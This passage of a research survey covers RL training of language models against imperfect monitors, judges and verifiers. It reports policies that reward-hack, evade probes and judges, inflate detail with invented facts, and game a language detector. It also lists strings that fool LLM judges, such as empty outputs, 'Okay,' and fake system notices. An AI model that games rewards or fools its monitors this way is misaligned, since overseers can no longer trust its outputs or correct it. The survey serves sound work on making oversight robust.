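| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 1.3 |

Doubling the intended rate from 5% to 10% quadrupled the actual rate. A developer who calibrates a filter on one kind of text and uses it on another could easily get a much stronger signal than planned.

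Weak or rare penalties did not stop hacking. The policies didn't need to evade the monitor, because hacking still increased their reward even with an occasional penalty. Stronger signals worked better, with a correlation of −0.65 between D and the share of runs that hacked or degenerated. Evasion also increased with D, but the correlation was much weaker, at about 0.24, and Wong and colleagues measured it only for probes.

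At the strongest setting, a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated. This penalty is six times the monitor score, so a correct answer that earns 3.5 points and has a monitor score of 0.6 ends up with −0.1. A trivial program that makes no attempt at the problem gets 0.32 if its monitor score is 0.03. GRPO reinforces the trivial program because its reward is higher, and once every output in a group earns about the same, the policy stops learning from the rewards. A fixed penalty can have a similar effect when the monitor wrongly flags most of a group, but a proportional penalty makes this more likely because it lowers the reward of nearly every output. Across all settings, only 12 of 670 runs degenerated, and two of those cases came from a change to the correctness reward, not from a monitor.

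A strong signal can also damage the monitor without any visible failure. In one run with a sensitive probe, the policy never hacked, but the probe initially wrongly flagged about 60% of outputs. Training reduced these false flags to almost none. However, when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a fixed set of hacks, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. If hacking had emerged later, the probe would probably have missed much of it.

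Training against monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity carries a similar risk. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found that the outcome depends on how training uses the monitor.

### Why perfect screening can fail

Screening gives the weakest signal of the three methods, because a dropped output has the same effect as one that earns the group's average. Screening with a judge brought no benefit over a penalty. Screening with a probe prevented the policy from learning to shift its internal activity to avoid detection, but policies could still exploit errors the probe had made from the start.

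Wong and colleagues also tested screening with a perfect monitor, which dropped every hack and nothing else. Hacking still took over in four of ten runs, because outputs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem counted as correct answers, not hacks. They stayed in the data and earned the full reward.

Replacing the tests therefore removes the penalty for a wrong answer. If the solution is correct, the output has a positive advantage whether or not it replaces the tests. If the solution is wrong, an honest output has a negative advantage, while one that replaces the tests with a version that accepts anything counts as a hack and has an advantage of zero. The policy does better on average by always replacing the tests. As it does so more often, more of its wrong answers become hacks, and eventually hacks outnumber correct answers.

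In the December 2025 runs, the trained policies hacked in 0.9% of test outputs after perfect screening and almost never after a perfect penalty. A penalty lowers the reward for replacing the tests whenever the solution is wrong. With only three seeds and half as many steps, perfect screening looked like a success, although attempts to replace the tests were already growing. Later, four in ten runs with perfect screening hacked, which is stronger evidence that screening is unsafe when the monitor covers only successful hacks.

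In the December runs with imperfect monitors, screening left policies 2.3 percentage points better at the real problems than penalties did at the same monitor accuracy. But four screening runs ended with a hacking rate above 20%, compared with one of an equal number of penalty runs. In one screening run, the monitor eventually dropped more than half of all outputs, and most of those that remained were hacks it had missed. Wong and colleagues later paired screening with more sensitive monitors to remove attempted hacks as well as successful ones.

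### Random errors did less harm than learnable ones

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, to separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from that of its weaknesses. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones at preventing hacking and improving performance on the real problems. The real probe had been 76% accurate on the fixed test and the real judge 86%, so a less accurate monitor could do as well or better if its errors were random.

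With random flips, rewording a hack does not change its chance of passing, so the policy has no evasive style to learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in a related experiment that policies stopped exploiting a systematic false acceptance when it worked only half the time. A policy can still learn that hacking increases its reward on average. By the formula above, a 70% monitor has R − F = 0.4, which is too low to make honesty the better-rewarded choice at w = 1. The 70% monitor's result therefore shows how poorly the real monitors worked, not that 70% accuracy is enough.

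The December runs seemed to show the opposite. Hacking stayed at zero in all three penalty runs that used a probe with 80% accuracy, but averaged 15% with a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, because the model hacked in one run. The likely explanation is that the December probe was trained on hacks from the same coding environment, whereas the later probe was trained on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, it also suppressed hacking. Collecting examples of the hack in advance helps a great deal, but a developer can do this only for a hack that has already appeared.

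The judges Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 had nearly identical results on the fixed test, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved more problems:

| Judge | Accuracy on the fixed test | Hacks caught | False rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 19.4% |

Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge also hacked less often, and the judge's accuracy fell less during training. More capable judges generally did better, although Wong and colleagues tested only four. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

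Replacing the judge after training would not have restored the lost accuracy. In three runs with Qwen3-235B as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in those runs also lost between 30% and 34% on the same outputs. A second judge used as an independent check could therefore fail along with the first. The confidence intervals are wide, at about 30 to 40 points, and all four judges used the same prompt, which may have given them a common weakness.

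### Easier problems and redesigned monitors

Easier training problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues compared the standard set, on which the model initially solved 20% of problems, with an easier set on which it solved 49%. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard set hacked, compared with 60% on the easier set, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Policies trained on the easier set also solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Extending these runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

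The formula suggests that easier problems also help a monitor because honest attempts earn more as s rises, so a weaker penalty is enough. Correct answers also lower a hack's advantage within its group, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones. They also switched to more capable judges and used probes for screening instead of penalties.

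In the first task, the policy answers patients' medical questions. Half the questions suggest a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one. An answer earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The policy learns to agree with patients' mistakes, although correct answers would earn more. The original probe did nothing to prevent this. The redesigned probe lowered the hacking rate by 22 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of policies trained without the loophole, and performance fell by 1.2%. The redesigned judge lowered the hacking rate by 23 points with no loss of performance.

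The probe achieved this despite being a poor detector. At its new threshold, it caught 75% of hacks on a fixed test but wrongly flagged 48% of legitimate answers. Penalizing nearly half of the legitimate answers could have done serious harm. Screening only removed the flagged answers from the data, and enough legitimate ones remained for the policy to keep learning.

In the second task, the policy writes one-paragraph biographies and earns rewards for detail, factual correctness and quality. The loophole doubles the reward for detail, and the policy responds by inventing facts. These are its average scores on test prompts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

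| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Loophole, redesigned judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole, redesigned probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The redesigned judge lowered the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, to zero by the study's measure. It needed both greater sensitivity and a more capable model to do this. It prevented most of the damage from the badly weighted reward, but the biographies were still less accurate than those from a policy trained without the loophole, scoring 0.32 for correctness instead of 0.49.

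The redesigned probe lowered the hacking rate by only 9 points. It caught 68% of hacks on a fixed test but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Screening and easier examples slightly worsened its results, so the design changes that helped in one task did not always help in another.

Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. The medical judge came closest, but it only reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole, which was above zero. Earlier accounts were more optimistic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a version with two environments, reported in its abstract performance comparable to training without a loophole and no significant increase in hacking. In an earlier abstract for the three-environment study, Wong and colleagues reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to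 0%. In the November 2026 version, they claim that only some methods returned hacking to its levels before training. All these results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model, in tasks where the researchers knew the loophole and could label every hack.

Ward and Hu (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, try to avoid choosing between penalizing and screening. In their experiments, both methods failed to stop hacking when the monitor was imperfect, and penalties led models to hack in ways the monitor missed. They instead add two sets of parameters to the model and let flagged outputs update only one set. They aim to concentrate hacking in that set, including hacking the monitor did not catch, so that a developer can remove those parameters.

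## What do false rejections do to the trained model?

A false rejection gives a correct answer the same reward as a wrong one. GRPO then makes that answer less likely, along with any style or notation that led to the rejection. The policy changes how it writes if it can learn to avoid the rejections that way. Otherwise, it learns more slowly and may never become as accurate as it would have without false rejections.

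### One rejected answer in a group of eight

Take eight outputs to one prompt, four correct and four wrong. Without errors, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Now suppose the filter wrongly rejects one correct answer. The mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.484, so the advantages become

accepted answers (3): (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29

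rejected correct answer (1): (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

wrong answers (4): (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

The advantages of the three accepted answers rise a little, but not enough to offset the drop for the rejected correct answer. The advantages of the four correct answers now add up to +3.10 instead of +4.

The update also teaches the policy a preference unrelated to correctness. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. If the other three correct answers are written as 1/3, their advantage is 2.07 higher than that of the answer written as 12/36. They have the same lead over the wrong answers, so within this group GRPO favors reduced fractions as strongly as it favors correct answers. Dropping the rejected answer would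 raise its advantage to zero, but the three accepted answers would still have an advantage of +1.15 each, and the policy would still learn to reduce its fractions.

False rejections do more harm when correct answers are rare. If the filter rejects the only correct answer in a group, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Some graders make most of their false rejections on these problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that had no reference answers and rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

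### Random rejections weaken the signal

Random errors shrink the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers. With a false-acceptance rate of a and a false-rejection rate of b, this difference is

J = 1 − a − b

If the policy is correct with probability s, the overall average reward is q = a + Js. Subtracting q and dividing by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)), gives the average advantages in a large group:

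correct answers: J(1 − s) / σ

wrong answers: −Js / σ

The gap between the average correct and the average wrong answer is J/σ. J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. In the group of eight, the filter rejected a quarter of the correct answers, so J was 0.75 and the gap was 0.75 / 0.484, or 1.55, down from 2.

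Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to model a whole GRPO run. In their model, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts without learning. So as long as J stays positive, verifier errors affect the speed of learning but not the final outcome. They estimate that training with a verifier at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

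They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. A program checked each solution against unit tests and reversed some verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. The policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
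| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Training with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers still improved the policy, but by 3.2 percentage points instead of 8. At the same J, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) found the opposite. In its experiments training two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy fell faster with false rejections than with false acceptances.

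The division by σ may explain this. When nearly all verdicts are the same, σ is small and the advantages are larger. On a hard problem, false rejections keep accepted answers rare, while false acceptances bring the acceptance rate closer to half, where σ is largest. On an easy problem the effects are reversed. If two verifiers have equal J and each makes only one kind of error, the one with false rejections leaves the stronger signal when the policy solves the problem less than half the time, and the one with false acceptances does when the policy solves it more than half the time. The policies in the Python experiment never solved more than about a fifth of the problems, whereas small models can solve many GSM8K problems, so both results may be right.

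### Does longer training make up the difference?

Rad and colleagues' model predicts that a run with a noisy verifier eventually reaches the same accuracy as a run with a perfect one, but their experiments don't show this. After 1,410 steps, every run with a noisy verifier was still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what would happen with more training.

Even in their model, false rejections make the last part of training slow because they keep σ well above zero. Without them, the verifier would accept almost everything once the policy was nearly perfect, so σ would shrink and GRPO would magnify the few remaining differences. With false rejections, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, instead of 1/t². Late in training, cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth therefore means multiplying the total training time by about 100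 instead of 10.

A KL penalty can make the loss in accuracy permanent. In the idealized case, training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). If the reference model solves 20% of problems and β is 0.1, the optimal policy solves more than 99.9% with a perfect verifier but only about 83% with J = 0.3. More training can't close this gap because the policy is already at its optimum. At β = 0.01, the gap practically disappears. Rad and colleagues derive a similar result for GRPO, in which J affects where training settles.

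Experiments with more computing power did not close the gap either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* increased the number of outputs per prompt, but returns diminished sharply and the loss of accuracy persisted. This is evidence that larger groups don't recover the lost accuracy, although the paper did not test whether training for much longer would.

The effect also depends on the starting model. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a set of 500 MATH problems after training with every reward reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for 30% of the questions, even though J was 0.4. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) reports that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training.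 Gupta and Joshi warn that part of this loss may come from the absence of clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Rejecting a format, then a language

A policy can learn to avoid a visible feature that is always rejected, but it can't learn to avoid random rejections. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested both kinds of rejection on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Since a program can compute every correct answer, the researchers could add chosen errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with 256 outputs per step and four per problem. Both models solved roughly 20% of the problems at the start.

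One rule rejected correct answers that contained `\[`, the LaTeX code that starts a displayed formula. The researchers chose `\[` because it was the most common formatting pattern in error-free training. Another rule rejected correct answers without `\[`. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems of the same kind on the first attempt.

| Correct answers that the verifier rejects | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
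|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| A random 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Those with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Those without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |

OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, but only 0.5 points when it rejected every correct answer with `\[`. Random rejections continue throughout training whatever the policy writes, but a policy that stops writing `\[` is graded correctly for the rest of the run. A policy that can trigger false acceptances, by contrast, is rewarded for continuing to do so.

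The recovery wasn't always complete. OLMo ended almost nine points lower when the rule required `\[`, although using `\[` looks no harder to learn than leaving it out. The reason is unclear, and Qwen did not show this drop.

A third rule shows more clearly how rejections can change how a policy writes. It gave zero reward to any correct answer that langdetect, an automatic language detector, classified as English. At first, the verifier rejected nearly every correct answer. But when one output in a group of four passed, its advantage was +1.73, so a few accepted answers were enough to start changing the policy. The false-rejection rate then fell quickly, and accuracy rose after a longer delay than with the format rules.

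Qwen escaped the rule by learning to answer in Chinese, and OLMo did so by learning to insert repetitive English words that got its responses past the detector. A developer watching only accuracy and the rejection rate would have seen both models recover and missed these changes. A falling rejection rate can mean that the policy has adopted the style the designer wanted or that it has learned to evade the filter.

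Some adaptations are harmless, such as the policies Gupta and Joshi mention that learned to box the final answer because the checker Math-Verify expected it. Rules about tone could do more damage. If a grader rejects every answer containing "I might be wrong", the policy learns to omit the phrase, even when a question is ambiguous and a warning would help the reader. None of these experiments used a perplexity filter, but by the same reasoning, such a filter would push a policy toward more predictable wording and away from unusual notation, whether or not the mathematics was right.

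### How often real checkers reject correct answers

The rejection rules in these experiments were artificial, but ordinary checkers make similar mistakes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, audited Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker for mathematics. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and collected 226,000 correctly formatted answers that the checker rejected. Two other language models judged these answers independently and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

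The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistakes. The false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, was lower. Judging by the number of problems, it seems to have been about 10%, in line with Huang and colleagues' results for rule-based verifiers in mathematics.

Most of the false rejections came from how the answer was written. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Next came formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. In one source of problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

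These mistakes removed much of the learning signal early in training. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 difficult questions, with eight outputs per question. Early on, the checker rejected all eight outputs for about half the questions in a batch, whereas the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. So the policy solved roughly 15% of the questions at least once but learned nothing from them.

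To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only what the rules reject. It added about 6% overhead to training. They used four sets of problems to compare policies trained with and without TinyV. One set, HardVerify-Math, has 250 questions whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Policy and checker | HardVerify-Math | Average of the other three sets | Average of all four |
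|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 49.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% | 60.0% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the improvement was on questions with hard-to-check answers. The training set also favored TinyV, because the researchers chose questions that had produced false rejections.

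Developers can instead train only on questions with simple numerical answers, which rules can check reliably. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 such questions. On HardVerify-Math, their policies scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower than those trained on the harder-to-check questions with rule-based checking. The two training sets differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that leaving out questions because they are hard to check can also lower performance.

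A second check also creates a new risk of accepting wrong answers, because it can only turn rejections into acceptances. Huang and colleagues used the same arrangement when their policy learned to answer with a single "{". Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

### A checker that rejects one language more than another

An average false-rejection rate can hide large differences between groups of outputs. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, asked three models the same 80 arithmetic problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and sampled eight answers to each version. They used a deliberately strict checker that accepted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly. It never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected these shares of the correct ones:

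| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The problem was formatting rather than Japanese itself. The checker rejected 308 correct Japanese answers from Qwen3-8B, and 307 of them had angle brackets around the number, as in `<18>`. A checker that ignored everything except digits would have accepted about 95% of the 308. The actual checker wrongly rejected the other two models' answers most often in English, mainly because of bold type or mathematical delimiters.

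A fixed test would not have revealed the large differences in error rates between languages. When Zhou and colleagues gave the checker a prepared set of answers with the same variations in all three languages, its error rates differed by less than one percentage point. The large differences appeared only with the models' own outputs, because formatting varied by model and language.

With no false acceptances, J is one minus the false-rejection rate. For Qwen3-8B, J starts at 0.93 in Chinese and 0.36 in Japanese, so the same checker initially provides a much weaker signal in Japanese. The policy could in principle learn to drop the brackets, as the arithmetic policies dropped `\[`. In a small training run with rule-based rewards, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the differences in the checker's error rate between languages did not shrink. The evaluation covered only 17 problems, too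 few to show whether longer training would have removed those differences.

In this case, changing the checker or the answer format is simpler than changing the training method. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give its final answer as a plain number, the differences in the checker's error rate disappeared. Accuracy in English and Japanese still differed by 15 percentage points, which shows that some of the difference came from the model's ability, not the checker.

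### Correcting the signal instead of the checker

If developers know the error rates, they can adjust the update instead of rechecking every rejection. Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. They call the first a backward correction. A correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the corrected reward

(r − a) / J

averages exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The disadvantage is that dividing by a small J also magnifies random variation. With J = 0.2, every chance fluctuation becomes five times as large.

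The second method, a forward correction, changes the weights in the update so that on average it points in the same direction as an update without errors. It needs only the false-rejection rate, which the system can estimate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rules rejected (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi).

The correction has to come after GRPO computes the advantages. It only shifts and rescales the reward, and GRPO would otherwise cancel both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

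Gupta and Joshi report that when false rejections depended on the answer's format, training scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the correction gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards. Uncorrected errors may also harm abilities outside the training task. In one of Cai and colleagues' comparisons, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, dropped from 73.9 to 43.9.

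These corrections use an average error rate and don't identify which correct answers the checker rejected. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the method by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. If a checker always rejects 12/36, a stronger update still favors 1/3. Overturning the rejection, as TinyV does, removes that preference. The corrections also assume that the error rate is the same for all correct answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when wrong reference answers followed the pattern of the model's own mistakes.

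### When learning slows and when it stops

False rejections mainly slow training when the policy can soon find an accepted way to write the same answer. In that case they also narrow how it writes, because training steers it away from the rejected form. They lower final accuracy when the policy can't avoid them and training ends too early to compensate, or when a KL penalty keeps it from reaching the accuracy it otherwise would. If the policy never produces an accepted answer to a certain kind of question, it can't learn from those questions.

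GRPO can reinforce an accepted form only if the policy sometimes writes in it. Suppose the policy does so once in a thousand outputs, and half of the outputs in that form are correct. With 256 outputs per step, the verifier accepts about one output every eight steps. That output gets a large advantage in its group, so the policy can slowly start to use the accepted form more often. If the policy never writes in that form, more steps or larger groups won't help.

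*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* gives the example of a verifier that rejects every answer from one domain. Training on that domain provides no useful signal, although the policy's answers there may still change as it learns from other questions. An input filter could have the same effect if, for example, it rejected all text in a particular script or every answer containing code.

The average reward can hide such a failure if the other domains are improving. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring false rejections separately for each language. They suggest inspecting the answer format when the rate in one language exceeds about 30% and the gap between languages exceeds about 20 percentage points, though these thresholds come from only three models. Measuring false rejections separately by subject or style of answer would also reveal a filter that had blocked one of them. To find out whether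 the blocked answers were correct, a developer has to grade a sample of them with something other than the filter.

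## When a filter blocks one exploit, does the policy find another?

In the most direct test of this question, blocking the exploit a policy had learned delayed reward hacking by only 10 or 20 training steps, because the policy learned another exploit. In other experiments, hacking stopped and did not return before training ended. The outcome depends on which flaws remain in the judge and whether the policy can learn to exploit them.

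### Four runs with one pattern blocked

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs on hard problems, each time with a rule that rejected one of the 14 planted patterns. The judge graded everything else as before, so the rule worked like an input filter. The detectors behind these rules were accurate, agreeing with human annotators on all 150 outputs checked from the evaluation logs.

In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. In the original runs, the policy had first exploited a different pattern, and it exploited that one again. A developer who tested the judge alone and banned the string it accepted most often would have chosen this filter, which didn't stop the exploit.

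In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Lyu and colleagues checked for exploitation every 10 steps, so the shorter delay was the smallest they could measure.

Exposure, the expected number of wrongly accepted outputs per step, correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it predicted a fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so the notice earned little more than the average reward and never spread. The policy exploited the claim about "advanced algorithms" instead.

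The timing of exploitation in the main runs gives a rough idea of how much time a block can buy. Exploitation began at about step

t = 281 / x^1.03

where x is the exposure of the pattern that the policy exploited first. If a filter blocks a pattern with an exposure of 4 and the next one has an exposure of 2, the expected start moves from about step 67 to about step 138. If the next one has an exposure of 0.1, it moves to about step 3,000, though this is far outside the range of the data. Blocking an exploit therefore helps most when the policy has no close second.

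Four runs are a small sample, and they don't show how often an ordinary policy already writes a second exploit. Lyu and colleagues had planted all 14 patterns in the policy, so it already wrote the alternatives. A policy that almost never writes such strings could take much longer to find a replacement.

### Hardening the judge

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repaired the judge instead of filtering its input, and the policy did not switch to another exploit in their runs. To find strings that changed a judge's verdict from "no" to "yes", they first took likely continuations of up to seven tokens from the judge model and tested each as a complete answer. For 22 of 24 pairings of a judge with a problem set, at least one of the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the problems.

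They then fine-tuned judges on 10,000 examples, half of which were answers the judge should reject. These included the strings alone, the strings inside plausible solutions, and realistic wrong answers. To test the result in training, they used Qwen3-30B as the judge and a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They did ten GRPO runs per setting, each with 500 steps and 8,000 outputs. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 outputs (2.5%).

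| Problems | Judge | False acceptances per run, mean | Median | Collapsed runs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 655 | 168 | 5 of 10 | 15.4% |
| MATH | Hardened | 42 | 40 | 0 of 10 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K | Original | 665 | 86 | 3 of 10 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K | Hardened | 27 | 17 | 0 of 10 | 12.8% |

The medians are a better guide than the means, because a single GSM8K run accounted for 5,629 of the original judge's false acceptances.

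With the original judge, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty. Hardening the judge cut these from 11,594 to 74 across the 20 runs, although the policy had found this exploit without being given any of the strings. A rule that rejects empty outputs would have caught them too, with almost no extra effort, but Li and colleagues did not test such a rule in training. Some policies had also begun to write text imitating chat markers or phrases like "You are a helpful assistant", so they might have switched to those exploits instead.

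Stopping the exploit did not always produce a useful policy. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the average output shrank to fewer than 30 words. In one GSM8K run, outputs became empty, although the judge wrongly accepted only 68 outputs throughout.

The hardened judges still had flaws. Li and colleagues repeated their search on two other models and found 3,954 new strings. At least one of these fooled the judge used in training on about 10% of problems, and the figure for the four hardened judges they tested ranged from 8.75% to 31%. Gupta and Joshi cite this range as a limit of the defence, but it counts a problem if any of the 3,954 strings works on it, so the rate for a given string is much lower. When Li and colleagues ran the search on the hardened Qwen3-30B itself, they found no strings that worked.

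The small size of the runs is a bigger reason for caution. Each produced 8,000 outputs in total. Huang and colleagues sampled more than that in a single step of the run in which their policy learned to write "{". A policy with hundreds of times as many attempts might find a string that the hardened judge still accepts.

A judge that rejects known strings can still have a different flaw. General-Verifier, another judge in the study, is a specialized model that reasons before its verdict, and it accepted almost none of the strings in the fixed test. But when Li and colleagues used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed, and it wrongly accepted about half of the outputs. If a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the solution.

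By contrast, the small policy did not exploit Omni-Judge, a specialized judge for mathematics, even when the judge was unrepaired. In three of the four problem sets, at least one string fooled the judge on over 96% of problems. But in that run the policy never produced the chat markers that would have fooled it, and the judge rejected the empty and garbled outputs the policy did write.

### Perplexity filters and text cleaners

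Li and colleagues also tested input cleaning on fixed outputs. Removing special tokens and standardizing the spacing did not make Qwen3-30B harder to fool. At least one string fooled it on 96% of problems before cleaning and 97% after.

A stricter test discarded every string that contained a special symbol, a chat role, a verdict word or a reference to the answer. This lowered Omni-Judge's rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's only from 98.3% to 94.5%. The word "Okay," alone made Qwen3-30B accept 85% of the MATH problems, and no reasonable filter would remove it.

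A perplexity filter would have similar trouble because the strings had perplexities of about 1 to 100, compared with a million or more for strings from gradient-based attacks.

No published training run appears to have tested whether putting a perplexity filter or a text cleaner in front of a reward model stops hacking or shifts it to another exploit. Gupta and Joshi's table of defences includes neither. The closest work is *KnowRL* (2025), in which a model writes its own tasks and earns rewards when its judgments about them agree. The model learned that certain keywords made agreement more likely, and it began to write tasks that were too easy or too complex. The training system then discarded tasks with high perplexity, tasks containing words such as "image" or "video", and near-copies of existing tasks. These filters screened tasks, not answers sent to a reward model, so they don't settle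 the question.

### Checks that close a whole class of exploits

Policies find few exploits against some judges. None of the six runs by Lyu and colleagues with the small judge xVerify led to exploitation. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify, the policy's score on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% in the final steps, with no late collapse.

Giving a verdict without writing out reasoning first is not enough to protect a judge, since the original Qwen3-30B judge also answered with a single token and was easy to fool. Huang and colleagues also point to training the judge specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones, which probably matters more.

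A check can also test the property the designer cares about. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic problems about trains. The model sees which trains go east and which go west, along with facts about their cars, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the model's rule gives the right label for each train. The model can therefore pass by listing answers, such as "train 0 goes east", without finding any rule.

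The researchers' alternative verifier renames all the trains and cars before testing the rule, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored each model's outputs with both verifiers. For the model trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores separated at about step 250, and by the end the ordinary score was about 3.5 points higher on a 10-point scale. For the model trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

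The exploit would have been harder to block with a text filter. A filter that rejected bare lists of names would catch the simple version, but GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list as a logical rule that mentioned individual cars. Renaming defeats both versions because it doesn't depend on how the list is written.

The evidence comes from one run per verifier on one kind of problem. The gap between the two scores also can't reveal an exploit that passes both verifiers, because both scores would rise together. The method works only where a designer can change a problem without changing its correct rule. This is easy when the change is renaming trains, but much harder when the task is writing an essay.

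### Which remaining flaws matter?

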